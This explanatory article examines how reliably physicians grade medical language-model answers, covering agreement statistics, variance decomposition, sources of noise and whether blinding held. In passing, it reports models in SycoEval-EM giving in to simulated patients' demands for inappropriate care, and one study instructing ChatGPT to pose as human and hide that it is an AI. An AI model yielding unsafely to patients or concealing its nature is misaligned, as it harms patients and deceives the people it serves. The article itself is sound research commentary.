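Krippendorff's alpha works for any number of graders, even if some have not graded every answer, and researchers can choose how much each kind of disagreement counts. For two graders and pass-or-fail grades, it is usually close to kappa. In the example, it would be 0.68 for the balanced set and 0.12 for the mostly passed set.

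The intraclass correlation, used for numerical ratings, estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from differences between the answers rather than from differences between graders or random error. If every answer gets a 4 or a 5, the answers vary so little that the correlation can be low even though no two graders ever differ by more than a point. The same thing happens to kappa when nearly every answer passes, because kappa is itself a form of intraclass correlation, as *Interrater agreement statistics under the two-rater dichotomous-response case with correlated decisions* notes. Versions of the intraclass correlation differ in whether they count a grader's general strictness as disagreement, and in whether they describe the scores of a single grader or the average of several, which is more reliable.

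| Statistic | When it fits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | Always worth reporting with the pass rate | High by chance when most answers get the same grade |
| Cohen's kappa | Two graders and separate categories | Falls sharply when one grade dominates |
| Weighted kappa | Two graders and an ordered scale | Depends on the weights |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Several graders or missing grades | Falls like kappa when one grade dominates |
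| Intraclass correlation | Numerical ratings | Low when the answers are alike; versions are not comparable |
| AC1 | One grade dominates, as a check on kappa | Can be high for random graders |
| Macro F1 | Criteria marked as met or not met | Does not correct for chance |

### Ten physicians and 200 questions

Many studies calculate these statistics from only two graders, but *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026) used ten. Its test set, MedQADE, contains 3,800 questions from flashcards that German medical students use to prepare for their state exam. Each question is a sentence with a gap, which five language models each filled with a word or short phrase. Physicians marked every answer correct or incorrect, or abstained if they lacked the expertise to judge it. They also rated each question as easy,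 medium or hard.

All ten physicians graded a shared core of 200 questions (1,000 answers), which gave the researchers 45 pairs of physicians to compare. Two physicians graded each of the remaining 3,600 questions, and the tenth physician added grades where those two had not produced a majority. The physicians worked alone and had no calibration sessions, in which graders compare practice scores and settle on a common approach. The results therefore show how far physicians agree when they have only written instructions.

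On average, a pair of physicians agreed on 84.1% of the answers, with a kappa of 0.612. Krippendorff's alpha for all ten was 0.598, and PABAK was 0.682. The effect in the invented sets also appears in the results for individual models. Only 13.6% of the answers from Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, counted as correct. Physicians agreed on 89.1% of its answers, with a kappa of 0.618. For the larger Gemma 3 27B, they agreed less often (82.9%), but kappa was slightly higher, at 0.656. The main difference is that the small model gave more wrong answers, but percent agreement alone would suggest that the physicians graded it more reliably.

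Parts of the design probably raised agreement. The grading screen showed the flashcard's answer, so physicians could compare a model's answer with it instead of relying on memory. The calculations also leave out any pair in which a physician abstained. The typical physician abstained on 2.7% of grades for the easiest questions and 13.7% for the hardest, so some of the most difficult judgments are missing. On the other hand, the researchers deliberately drew 80% of the questions from those for which no model had reproduced the flashcard's answer word for word, which probably made the grading harder.

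Philipp and colleagues also compared each physician with the majority view of the other nine, and found 88.3% agreement and a kappa of 0.709. These figures are higher than those for pairs of physicians because a majority vote reduces the effect of any one physician's unusual grades. Comparing graders with a consensus therefore tends to produce higher agreement than comparing the same graders with each other.

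The physicians agreed much less about how difficult the questions were. Alpha was 0.208, even though a disagreement between easy and medium counted only a quarter as much as one between easy and hard. The instructions described what made an answer correct, but left difficulty to each physician's own impression.

### Narrow questions and broad ratings

Physicians can reach much higher agreement when the question is narrow. In *SycoEval-EM* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), language models played emergency doctors while a simulated patient pressed for care that guidelines advise against: a CT scan for a low-risk headache, antibiotics for viral sinusitis or opioids for back pain. Two physicians independently read 95 of the conversations and judged whether the model had given in. One said yes for 45.3% of them and the other for 44.2%. Kappa was 0.936, which implies that they disagreed on three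 conversations.

The same two physicians agreed slightly less on whether the model had refused appropriately, with a kappa of 0.895. For this they also had to judge whether it had addressed the patient's concern and offered a suitable explanation or alternative. They differed more over evasive replies, which one physician judged to occur in 5.3% of conversations and the other in 10.5%.

*LiveMedBench* (Yan, Ji and colleagues, 2026), the test set built from online medical cases, also uses narrow criteria, such as whether an answer identifies norovirus as the likely cause. Two physicians checked model answers to 50 cases against 292 such criteria, and the macro F1 between them was 0.89.

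Some criteria marked as met or not met produce less agreement. In the HealthBench data that Borgohain and Mariathas analysed, most criteria called for an evaluation, such as whether advice was appropriate. Physicians marked them as met 77% of the time, and pairs of physicians agreed about 78% of the time. Together, these figures give a kappa of roughly 0.38 and an AC1 of roughly 0.66.

For MedHELM, a large collection of medical tests, Bedi, Cui and colleagues (2025) had 20 clinicians give answers broad ratings from 1 to 5 for accuracy, completeness and clarity. At least two clinicians rated each of the 56 tasks, which consisted of 31 clinical notes and 25 replies to patients' questions. The intraclass correlation between clinicians was 0.43. The journal version, *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* (2026), attributes this modest figure to the "inherent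 subjectivity" of clinical assessment.

Agreement between individual clinicians was probably lower than 0.43. The researchers had already adjusted each clinician's ratings to the same average and spread, which removes differences in strictness. They also used a version of the intraclass correlation that describes the average of two clinicians' ratings, and the usual conversion to a single clinician gives about 0.27. The 0.43 is also an average over pairs of clinicians, some of whom may have had only two answers in common, too few for a meaningful correlation.

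The low correlation could reflect similar quality among the answers as well as subjectivity. If the answers differed little in quality, the correlation would be low even among clinicians with the same standards. The study's automated graders gave average clarity ratings between 4.74 and 4.97 out of 5, so the answers may have differed too little, at least in clarity, for clinicians' ratings to correlate strongly.

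| Study | What physicians or clinicians judged | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | Whether a model gave in to a patient's demand | Kappa 0.94 |
| Yan and colleagues | Whether an answer met a specific criterion | Macro F1 0.89 |
| Philipp and colleagues | Whether a short answer was correct | Kappa 0.61, alpha 0.60 |
| Borgohain and Mariathas | Whether an answer met a general criterion | Kappa about 0.38 |
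| Bedi and colleagues | Overall quality on five-point scales | Intraclass correlation 0.43 |
| Philipp and colleagues | How difficult a question was | Alpha 0.21 |

The table suggests that agreement falls as questions become broader, but the figures are on different scales and come from different kinds of answers. For example, macro F1 may make agreement in LiveMedBench look higher than kappa would. The best evidence for the pattern comes from MedQADE, where the same ten physicians judged the same 200 questions. Their alpha was 0.60 for correctness and 0.21 for difficulty.

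### What high agreement cannot show

Agreement statistics can't reveal a mistake that all the graders make, and they can fall when one grader catches it. Suppose that in the balanced set, ten of the 42 answers that both physicians passed recommend a dangerous dose, and neither physician noticed. Kappa is still 0.68. If one physician had noticed the doses and failed all ten answers, agreement would have dropped to 74% and kappa to 0.48.

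If graders calibrate by discussing practice cases until they agree, their later scores will probably match better. This may be because the discussion cleared up a vague instruction, or because the most senior or most confident physician persuaded the rest. Kappa rises in both cases, so the increase doesn't show whether physicians outside the study would give the same grades. MedQADE's 0.612 may therefore be more informative about physicians in general than a higher figure from a panel that trained together.

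High agreement can also mean that the question was easy. The physicians in Peng and colleagues' study only had to recognise whether the model had agreed to prescribe opioids to a patient with back pain, which many people without medical training could probably do. The researchers had already used guidelines to decide whether the patient should get them. The kappa of 0.936 is good evidence that the study accurately counted how often models gave in, but it doesn't suggest that physicians would agree nearly as well on the right treatment in a less clear-cut case.

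Agreement depends on the choice of cases as much as on the choice of question. Borgohain and Mariathas cite research in which pathologists reading breast biopsies reached 75.3% agreement overall, but only 48% on atypia, a borderline category between harmless and cancerous tissue. If the researchers had left out the borderline biopsies, the same pathologists would have seemed more reliable. Likewise, a test of a language model can look reliable because most of the answers are plainly good or bad.

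### Labels, intervals and pairs of graders

Many papers translate these statistics into words. On the most common scale, which Landis and Koch published in 1977, agreement is "moderate" above 0.40, "substantial" above 0.60 and "almost perfect" above 0.80. *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes that Landis and Koch acknowledged these boundaries were arbitrary. In MedQADE, the mean kappa of 0.612 barely counts as "substantial", while the alpha of 0.598 for the same grades is "moderate". Labels also differ between fields. Trials of the American psychiatric manual DSM-5 found a kappa of 0.28 for major depression and classed it as "questionable", according to Borgohain and Mariathas, while the same value is "fair" on the Landis and Koch scale.

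The labels are even less suitable for AC1. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns against applying the Landis and Koch scale to AC1, because AC1 and kappa values are not comparable. Yan and colleagues applied it when two physicians checked the quality of the LiveMedBench cases. One physician approved 97.95% of the patient descriptions and the other approved all of them. AC1 was 0.979, which they called "almost perfect" agreement, but kappa would be 0. Both physicians clearly thought well of the descriptions, but because one never rejected any, the result doesn't show that they could agree on which ones were bad.

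A coefficient without an interval can suggest more precision than the data support. Even with 100 answers, the usual 95% interval for the kappa of 0.68 in the balanced set runs from about 0.54 to 0.82, which covers three of Landis and Koch's labels. For the kappa of 0.11, it runs from about −0.14 to 0.36. Peng and colleagues give no interval for their kappa of 0.936, but with three disagreements in 95 conversations, it would run from roughly 0.82 to 0.99. The MedHELM preprint reports a wide interval of 0.30 to 0.59 for its figure of 0.43, and an even wider one of 0.20 to 0.95 for clinical notes alone.

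Most intervals also leave out the uncertainty that comes from which physicians did the grading. Philipp and colleagues calculated theirs by resampling the questions while keeping the same ten physicians, so the intervals show only how much the results might change with different questions. This omission matters most for studies with only two graders, such as *SycoEval-EM* and *LiveMedBench*, because their results describe a single pair of people.

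*Monitoring Covid-19 on social media using a novel triage and diagnosis approach* (2021) shows how much measured agreement can depend on which two doctors are compared. Three doctors, A, B and C, answered the same two questions. On the first, A and C agreed most, with an AC1 of 0.72, compared with 0.55 for A and B and 0.53 for B and C. On the second, A and C agreed least, with a kappa of 0.40, while each had a kappa of 0.64 with B. If the study had used only A and C, it would have reported higher agreement on the first question than on the second, and readers could not have known that a different pair would have reversed that order.

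## Why physicians disagree about the same answer

Two physicians can apply the same criterion to the same answer and grade it differently for several reasons. The grader who thought "call the doctor" was too weak a warning for the man with swollen ankles may be stricter than her colleagues about everything. She may once have missed a case of heart failure and now look for this warning in particular. Or she may have graded the answer at the end of a long shift and would pass it if she saw it again next week.

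*Noise* (Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, 2021) defines noise as unwanted variation in judgments of the same case. In a summary of the book, Sibony and Sunstein explain its sources using two criminal judges. Level noise is the difference between the judges' average sentences. Pattern noise, which they say is often the largest source, occurs when, for example, a generally lenient judge is harsh towards repeat offenders. Occasion noise is the day-to-day variation in one judge's decisions about the same case.

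Each source of disagreement calls for a different response. Researchers can adjust for a physician who is strict about everything, and they can add graders to reduce the effect of one person's bad day. A physician's particular concern about heart failure is harder to treat as a mistake, because she may be right.

Borgohain and Mariathas's analysis of HealthBench grades is the largest attempt to find out why physicians disagree. Each case is one answer checked against one criterion, and physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the 29,511 cases.

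This split rate is easy to overlook because HealthBench calls the criteria "consensus criteria". *RubricsTree* (2026), which uses them to train a language model, describes them as "deterministic, unambiguous, and agreed upon across raters" and gives emergency referral as an example. Physicians may well agree that an answer should send a patient with an emergency to hospital, but they split on 25.8% of emergency referral cases because they disagreed about whether particular answers had done this properly.

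### Splitting up the variation

Borgohain and Mariathas's main method is variance decomposition, which estimates how much of the variation in grades is associated with each factor in the data. Physicians marked 77% of the criteria as met and the rest as not met. If some physicians passed nearly everything and others almost nothing, much of this variation would be associated with the physician. If answers nearly always met some criteria and rarely met others, much of it would be associated with the criterion. The remainder is the variation these factors don't explain.

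| Factor | Variance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Which physician gave the grade | 0.0043 | 2.4% |
| Which criterion the physician applied | 0.0286 | 15.8% |
| Remainder | 0.1477 | 81.8% |

The figure for physicians means that a fairly strict physician, one standard deviation stricter than average, passes about 7 percentage points fewer answers than the average physician. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the grades of the seven physicians whose grading looked most unusual, the share of split cases fell by only 0.06 percentage points. Level noise is therefore small in HealthBench, and a study would gain little by screening out harsh or lenient graders.

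The remaining 81.8% of the variation includes both disagreement between physicians about the same case and real differences in quality between answers. Borgohain and Mariathas's statistical model can't separate the two because it has no term for the case. They equate the 81.8% with pattern noise and occasion noise combined, which would mean that nearly all the variation comes from physicians judging the same case differently.

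Suppose that physicians apply a single criterion to 100 answers, and they all pass the same 77 and fail the same 23. Physician identity would explain none of the variation in grades, because every physician has the same pass rate, and criterion identity would explain none, because there is only one criterion. Together they would leave 100% of the variation unexplained, even though the physicians never disagreed.

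Other analyses do include the missing term. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025) treats differences between the systems under evaluation as the quantity being measured, and separates them from differences between raters. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), on judging whether second-language responses are appropriate, reports a variance of 0.871 for the response, 0.145 for the human rater and 0.391 for the remainder, which is 28% of the total. Without a term for the response, the remainder would have included that variance too and risen to about 90%, and the ratings would have seemed to be mostly noise.

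### How much of the variation is disagreement

Borgohain and Mariathas do not separate disagreement from differences between answers, but their figures allow a rough estimate. Suppose a share p of all physicians would pass an answer. The variance of their grades for that answer is p × (1 − p). Two physicians chosen at random disagree, with one passing it and the other failing it, with probability 2 × p × (1 − p). The variance within a case is therefore half the rate at which pairs of physicians disagree.

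About three fifths of the variation in HealthBench grades comes from physicians disagreeing about the same answer, and the rest comes from differences between cases. Pairs of physicians disagreed about 22% of the time, so the average variance within a case is about 0.11, which is 61% of the total variance of 0.18. The next table combines this estimate with the published shares.

| Source of variation | Approximate share |
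|---|---|
| Physicians' general strictness | 2% |
| Other disagreement about the same answer | 59% |
| Differences between criteria | 16% |
| Differences between answers judged on the same criterion | 23% |

The last two rows are less certain than the first two. When Borgohain and Mariathas let each physician be stricter on some criteria than on others, the criterion's share fell by half. If that half is disagreement, differences between criteria account for about 8% and differences between answers for about 31%. The total for disagreement stays at 61%.

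If 61% of the variation comes from disagreement, about 39% is shared between physicians, which is consistent with the kappa of roughly 0.38 for these grades. This agreement is poor, but much better than one would infer from a remainder of 81.8%.

The correction also affects two of Borgohain and Mariathas's comparisons. They call the 81.8% "strikingly consistent" with research on medical students that attributed about 80% of error variance to the individual test item. But the 80% is a share of the error, whereas the 81.8% is a share of all variation, including real differences. They also contrast their 2.4% with the intraclass correlation of 0.43 that Bedi and colleagues found between clinicians in MedHELM. The 0.43 measures how far clinicians agree, so higher is better, but the 2.4% measures how much physicians differ in strictness, so lower is better. The comparable HealthBench figure is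 0.38, against roughly 0.27 for a single MedHELM clinician.

### What two graders can reveal

In 94.1% of cases, only two physicians gave grades. When they disagree, nobody can tell whether most physicians would side with one of them or the profession is evenly divided. Even when they agree, the profession may still be divided, because two physicians will agree half the time on an answer that splits it evenly.

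The overall disagreement rate has the same ambiguity. Pairs of physicians would disagree 22% of the time if about 13% of physicians dissented from the majority view on every case, or if the profession were evenly divided on 44% of cases and unanimous on the rest. In the first situation, nearly every case has a clear majority answer, and a larger panel would usually find it. In the second, 44% of cases have no majority answer, so a study that reports one correct grade for each of them is reporting a view that only half of physicians hold.

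Having only two graders also makes explanations look weaker than they are. Borgohain and Mariathas tested many possible causes of disagreement, and the best explained only about 3% of the variation in which cases split. But some of that variation is luck, because even when physicians are evenly divided about an answer, whether a case splits depends on which two grade it. A factor can also double the chance of a split and still explain very little of the variation, because most cases don't split either way.

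This also limits what their attempts to predict splits can show. One statistical model used simple features such as the length of the answer and the wording of the criterion. Given one split case and one unanimous case, it would pick out the split one 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Models that used a numerical summary of the full text did no better than chance. In research they cite on eye scans for diabetic damage, a model had a 78% success rate at picking out the scans that experts disagreed about. Disagreement may be harder to predict from text than from images, but a test with ten grades per case might also have given a clearer result.

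### Borderline answers and specialists

Physicians disagree more about mediocre answers than about good ones. Borgohain and Mariathas measured quality by the share of passing grades. Physicians split on 1.9% of cases where this share was above 94%, and on 38.5% of cases where it was below half.

This pattern is partly arithmetic. If two physicians grade each case and 95% of all their grades are passes, at most 10% of the cases can be splits, because each split includes a failing grade. A pass rate near 50% allows far more. Borgohain and Mariathas recognised this and repeated the analysis with a measure of quality that left out the grade in question. The effect remained, but the share of variation it explained fell from 8.3% to 3.0%. They also conclude that physicians agree about clearly bad answers, but the published rates are less convincing evidence for this because the lowest group includes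 everything with a pass rate below half, which mixes very bad answers with borderline ones.

Many of the hard-to-grade responses in *ClinConsensus* were broadly plausible but left something implicit, such as when to seek emergency care, which medicines to avoid or when to have a follow-up visit. The amlodipine answer, with its mild warning about breathlessness, fits this description.

Specialty might also matter, since a cardiologist and a family doctor could hold different views about swollen ankles. HealthBench's data do not include the graders' specialties, so Borgohain and Mariathas guessed each physician's specialty from the kind of case they graded most, after a language model had sorted the cases by specialty. On average, only 42% of a physician's cases fell within the guessed specialty, so many of the guesses may be wrong. The researchers found no detectable difference when physicians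 graded within their guessed specialty, but they say the test could have missed a real effect.

Disagreement also varied with the specialty of the case. Physicians split on 25.0% of ophthalmology cases, 24.1% of emergency medicine cases and 20.8% of family medicine cases. The overall variation was larger than chance would explain, but no two specialties differed reliably from each other.

Evidence from outside HealthBench suggests that matching specialists to cases would not remove disagreement. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) describes an audit of 124 urology consultations, in which an AI system flagged possible problems. Three academic urologists read the same transcripts and applied the same guidelines, but their agreement on which flags were meaningful was only "slight to fair".

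### Missing information or unsettled medicine

Borgohain and Mariathas's most interesting result concerns uncertainty. Physicians had separately agreed on labels for 711 HealthBench conversations, which supplied 8,526 cases. The labels distinguish real medical uncertainty from uncertainty that more information could reduce, because the patient left something out or wrote ambiguously.

| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Split |
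|---|---|---|
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 3,420 | 28.0% |
| Real medical uncertainty only | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Neither | 2,730 | 13.2% |

Missing information multiplied the odds of disagreement among physicians by 2.55 (95% interval, 2.13 to 3.06), while real medical uncertainty had no detectable effect. Under a different set of labels, physicians also disagreed more often when the conversation had too little context (35.3% of cases) than when it had enough (25.8%). Borgohain and Mariathas conclude that missing information contributes more to disagreement than unsettled medicine does, and that test designers could reduce disagreement by supplying the missing details.

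The finding about missing information is fairly strong, although the researchers did not add or remove details to test it. Conversations with missing context may also differ from the others in other ways, such as which criteria physicians applied. Researchers could settle this by adding the missing details to the same conversations and having physicians grade the new answers.

What the criteria measure may also explain the finding about medical uncertainty. The three groups in the table have an average split rate of 19.2%, exactly the rate that Borgohain and Mariathas report for HealthBench's "hedging" cases, which concern whether an answer expresses a suitable amount of doubt. The labelled cases therefore probably all come from that part of the test. Suppose the evidence doesn't settle whether the man with swollen ankles should take less amlodipine or switch to another drug. One physician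 would lower the dose and another would switch, but both could agree that a good answer says either is reasonable. They would both mark such an answer as meeting the criterion, and the data wouldn't show that they disagreed about the treatment.

In *AcuityBench* (2026), a test of whether models recognise how urgently a patient needs care, one physician reviewed GPT-5.4's answers to 20 highly ambiguous cases. The physician scored the model's description of the uncertainty at 4 or 5 out of 5 every time, but agreed with its decision about urgency in only 10 cases and with the middle rating of a physician panel in 6. This is one reviewer and one model, but it shows that a physician can approve of how an answer expresses doubt and still disagree with what it recommends.

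The low split rate is also unsurprising if HealthBench's physicians understood the label much as *ClinAlign* defines it. *ClinAlign* uses a similar scheme, in which uncertainty is irreducible if nobody can resolve it remotely and the patient needs an examination or a test. Many such cases have an obvious right answer. A chatbot can't tell whether the man's ankles are swelling because of his tablets or his heart, but physicians would probably agree that someone should examine him.

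When information is missing, physicians may disagree about how a model should respond. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), two clinicians assessed whether models showed appropriate uncertainty when part of a patient's message was missing. One clinician's score was 0.52 and the other's was 0.70. The paper suggests that they may have applied different but defensible policies, with one wanting models to ask for the missing details before advising and the other wanting them to give safety advice straight away while admitting what is unknown.

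Both readings fit the HealthBench figures, and choosing between them would require physicians to grade the clinical advice itself in cases where the medicine is unsettled. Until someone collects those grades, the 13.4% should not count as evidence that physicians agree about contested treatments. A test that filled in the missing details might produce more consistent grades but cover less of what a chatbot has to deal with, because real patients leave things out.

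### Disagreement in clinical practice

Physicians also disagree when they diagnose patients, so vague criteria and unfamiliar AI answers are not the only causes of disagreement in HealthBench. In the breast biopsy research that Borgohain and Mariathas cite, 115 US pathologists agreed with a panel of three experts 75.3% of the time overall, 48% for atypia and 96% for invasive cancer. All three experts agreed on only 75% of the biopsies before discussing them.

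These figures come from a set of biopsies chosen to be difficult. The ASCO Post's *Some Diagnostic Variability in Interpreting Breast Biopsy Slides* reports an estimate that, with an everyday mix of patients, the panel would confirm 92.3% of diagnoses overall but only about 38% of atypia diagnoses.

In a follow-up, 49 pathologists read the same slides again at least nine months later. This made it possible to compare how often pathologists agreed with their own earlier readings and how often they agreed with each other.

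| Diagnosis | Agreement with own earlier reading | Agreement between pathologists |
|---|---|---|
| Invasive cancer | 92% | 89% |
| Ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form of cancer | 84% | 79% |
| Atypia | 53% | 43% |
| Benign without atypia | 84% | 77% |

Pathologists contradicted their own earlier readings roughly 70% to 82% as often as they contradicted a colleague's, depending on the diagnosis. Most of the apparent disagreement between two pathologists may therefore come from each one's own inconsistency.

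*Noise is an underrecognized problem in medical decision making* (Dlugos, Mazwi and colleagues, 2025) describes the same tendency in surgeons who judged 19 test cases and later judged them again. In 12 of the cases, at least 20% of the responses changed. The surgeons also disagreed with each other, and more than 90% of them gave the same response in only five cases.

In psychiatry, two clinicians may also disagree because they received different information. In the trials reported in *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* (2013), two clinicians interviewed each patient separately. *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part III* reports that the interviews were between four hours and two weeks apart. A patient could have felt different or mentioned different things the second time. This cannot explain disagreement among HealthBench graders, who all read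 the same text.

The trials obtained usable results for 23 diagnoses. Kappa among adults was 0.78 for major neurocognitive disorder (which includes dementia) and 0.67 for post-traumatic stress disorder, far above the 0.28 for major depression. Kappa also varied between hospitals. For bipolar I disorder, it was 0.73 at the Mayo Clinic and 0.27 at a site in San Antonio.

The researchers suggest that overlapping conditions partly explain the low figure for depression. One clinician might diagnose a patient with post-traumatic stress disorder, depression, an anxiety disorder and an alcohol problem. Another might attribute all the same symptoms to post-traumatic stress disorder. They would disagree about the other three diagnoses even if both noticed everything the patient described. Similarly, two physicians grading a chatbot's answer may both notice that the warning about breathlessness is mild,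 and differ only over whether the criterion allows it.

### Grading the same answer twice

No physician in the HealthBench data graded the same case twice, so nobody knows how much of the disagreement is occasion noise, meaning that the same physician would grade the same case differently at another time. Borgohain and Mariathas suggest that occasion noise could make up 20% to 40% of the remainder in their analysis, but they base this on the pathologists' second readings of atypia, and judging a written answer is a different task. They name repeat grading as the most important next step.

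Repeat grading compares how often physicians contradict their own earlier grades with how often they contradict each other's. Pairs of physicians disagreed on about 22% of HealthBench cases. If physicians also reversed 22% of their own grades, inconsistency alone could explain the disagreement. If they never reversed a grade, all of the disagreement would reflect settled differences of view. If they reversed 11%, about half would come from inconsistency and half from differences of view.

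The gap between readings has to be long enough for physicians to forget their first grades, or they will seem more consistent than they are. But over a long gap a physician may also learn something, such as a new guideline, and then a changed grade reflects a changed opinion rather than inconsistency.

A physician who gives an answer the same grade twice may still be wrong, since she may have overlooked the same sentence both times. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* distinguishes criteria that have a right answer from those that require judgment. An AI-written note either preserves an instruction to seek emergency care or it doesn't, so if two clinicians disagree about that, one of them has made a mistake. Clinicians can have good reasons to disagree about whether a note is complete enough, and the paper recommends recording that disagreement. Asking physicians to explain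 their grades on both readings would help researchers tell a repeated oversight from a considered view.

A repeat study would not have to be large. If physicians regraded 1,000 of the HealthBench cases, the margin of error on the reversal rate would be about 3 percentage points, which is small enough to tell 11% from 22%.

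## Blinding, and what graders can still recognise

A physician who distrusts chatbots may mark an answer down because she thinks a chatbot wrote it, and an enthusiast may mark it up. Blinding should prevent both by hiding the source of each answer, but it fails if graders can work out the source from the text.

### How researchers hide the source

Researchers usually start by removing anything that identifies an answer's author. *Comparison of Ophthalmologist and Large Language Model Chatbot Responses* (Bernstein, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared ChatGPT 3.5 with ophthalmologists who had answered patients' questions on an online forum. The researchers deleted the doctors' signatures and left out posts that mentioned an institution or the forum itself. They also told the chatbot to answer as a human and not to reveal that it was an AI. When graders see two answers side by side, researchers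 also need to randomise the order. Otherwise, a grader who recognises the chatbot in position A once can recognise it every time.

An answer's layout can reveal its source even when the name is removed. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) displayed all answers in an identical format. It treated comparisons with visible citations as secondary evidence, because AI systems differ in what they cite and how. In *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, Franke Föyen, Zapel and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-4 with the experts who answer readers' letters about mental health in a Swedish newspaper, and removed the bullet points from GPT-4's answers. In *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians*, Buckley, Conci and colleagues (2025) built a system called CaBot to imitate the physicians who discuss difficult cases in the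 *New England Journal of Medicine*, and this imitation helped hide which text came from the model.

Some researchers also rewrite the answers. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) tested Google's AMIE system on 98 patients at a Boston clinic. AMIE tended to list more possible diagnoses than the clinicians who later saw the same patients, so the researchers cut both lists to the same length. A language model then put both treatment plans into the same template, and the researchers checked 270 of the results for changes in meaning.

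Researchers can also hide from graders that a study involves AI. In *Assessment of Large Language Model Performance*, Mehta, Haddad and colleagues (2025) gave ten experts six or seven answers each to an essay question from a medical school. The experts learned only after scoring that an AI had written two of them. This isn't possible when the graders are also the study's authors, as in the work of Ayers and colleagues and in *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, the study of medicines advice from Hannover Medical School. Such graders know the hypothesis, and may know from earlier papers that chatbots tend to write more.

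### Checking whether the blind held

Researchers can test whether blinding worked by asking graders to guess who wrote each answer. If the answers come equally from two sources, random guesses would be right about half the time.

| Study | Graders | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|
| *Human vs. artificial intelligence* | 3 physicians | 98.6%, 100% and 100% |
| Bernstein and colleagues | 8 ophthalmologists | 61% (individuals 45% to 74%) |
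| *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* | 8 internists | 59% |
| Mehta and colleagues | 10 subject experts | 53% |
| Franke Föyen and colleagues | 43 psychologists and psychotherapists | 45% |
| Buckley and colleagues (CaBot) | 5 internists | 26% |

The blinding failed in Hannover. The researchers had disguised the 70 pairs of answers much as Ayers and colleagues did, but the three graders between them failed to recognise only one of ChatGPT's. Length probably helped them, since ChatGPT's answers had a median of 186 words and the physicians' 77. The graders preferred the physician's answer in 207 of 210 comparisons. Bias alone is unlikely to explain the gap, because ChatGPT 3.5 made serious mistakes, such as describing Actrapid, a brand of insulin, as a painkiller. But the results don't show how much of the gap came from these mistakes and how much from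 the graders knowing which answer was the chatbot's.

Recognising the source can also make graders look more reliable. Krippendorff's alpha in Hannover was 0.943 for which answer was better, 0.789 for quality of information, 0.486 for whether an answer contained a factual error, and −0.160 for quality of language. Three graders who all recognise the chatbot and expect it to do badly will agree on the better answer without weighing what either one says, but they have to check the content to find an error. The 0.943 also depends on how the choices are recorded. It matches the value for choices recorded as "answer A" or "answer B". If they were recorded as "physician" or "chatbot", alpha would be close to 0, because nearly all the choices would be the same.

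Bernstein and colleagues report that a panel of ophthalmologists told human answers from a chatbot's with 61.3% accuracy, yet called 40% of the human answers "definitely" AI-written. These results are inconsistent. The counts in the paper's table give an accuracy of 57%, and they imply that the panel used "definitely AI" more often for human answers than for the chatbot's. If the labels "definitely human" and "definitely AI" are swapped, the counts give exactly 61.3% and also reproduce another statistic in the text. Most likely, the table reverses the two labels, which would mean that the panel called 40% of the human answers definitely human. With either labelling, the ophthalmologists did somewhat better than chance but were often wrong.

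CaBot's graders guessed the source correctly in only 16 of 62 attempts (26%). If they had been unable to tell the texts apart, they would have been right about half the time. They seem to have noticed a real difference and drawn the wrong conclusion from it. One grader attributed "human speech patterns" to CaBot's text and "AI speech patterns" to the physician's. A blind works when graders' beliefs about the source are unrelated to the true source, so a rate of 26% is about as bad as one of 74%. The graders also rated CaBot's discussions higher on all four measures of quality. If they favoured writers they took to be human, their mistake would have raised CaBot's scores.

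"Can't tell" replies also need careful interpretation. In *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, an earlier version of the *Science* paper, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024) disguised the answers in their emergency department experiment by reducing each one to a ranked list of at most five diagnoses and having a language model spell out the abbreviations. Two physicians then graded 945 lists. One guessed the source correctly for 14.8% of them and the other for 2.7%, and the paper concludes that the blinding succeeded.

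Both graders answered "can't tell" for about 84% of the lists, which supports that conclusion for most of the data. But if the percentages are shares of all the lists, the first physician's guesses were right about nine times in ten and the second's were wrong more than four times in five, and neither pattern looks like chance. Both graders were also authors of the paper and had read the patients' full records to establish the correct diagnoses.

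### Recognising AI and recognising a model

Telling AI from a human is a different task from telling one model from another. A grader may be sure that no doctor wrote the reply to the man with swollen ankles without knowing whether it came from Claude or Gemini.

*Response Quality of AI-Generated Answers to Orthodontic Patient Concerns* (Ozcan and Allaf, 2026) compared Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. After three orthodontists had scored the answers, the researchers showed each of them 30 answers again and asked which model had written each one. They were right 42%, 38% and 47% of the time, against 33% for random guessing. Kappa between their guesses and the truth was 0.13, 0.07 and 0.20. The researchers conclude that the blinding worked, and the graders clearly could not identify the models reliably. However, all three graders scored above chance, and with so few guesses each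 rate has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points. The test also does not show whether orthodontists can tell AI answers from human ones, because no human wrote any of the answers.

How a study should test its blinding depends on what it compares. When a study ranks models against each other, a general dislike of AI should lower all the scores by a similar amount and leave the ranking much the same, but a preference for one company's model could change it. When a study compares models with doctors, graders' ability to tell AI answers from doctors' answers matters more than which model they prefer.

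Graders who recognise text as AI-written can bias a comparison between models even when they can't tell which model wrote it. In *Confidence without consensus?*, reviewers identified 56.8% of GPT's urology abstracts as AI-written but only 40.0% of Claude's. If reviewers mark down text they believe to be AI-written, GPT will lose more points than Claude.

### What knowing the source does to scores

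The cleanest way to measure a label's effect is to change only the label. *Me vs. the machine?* showed people advice from ChatGPT and told some of them that another online worker had written it. Those who knew the real source rated the same advice as less effective, lower in quality and less authentic. In *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, people found health advice more credible when the researchers attributed it to a nurse rather than to AI.

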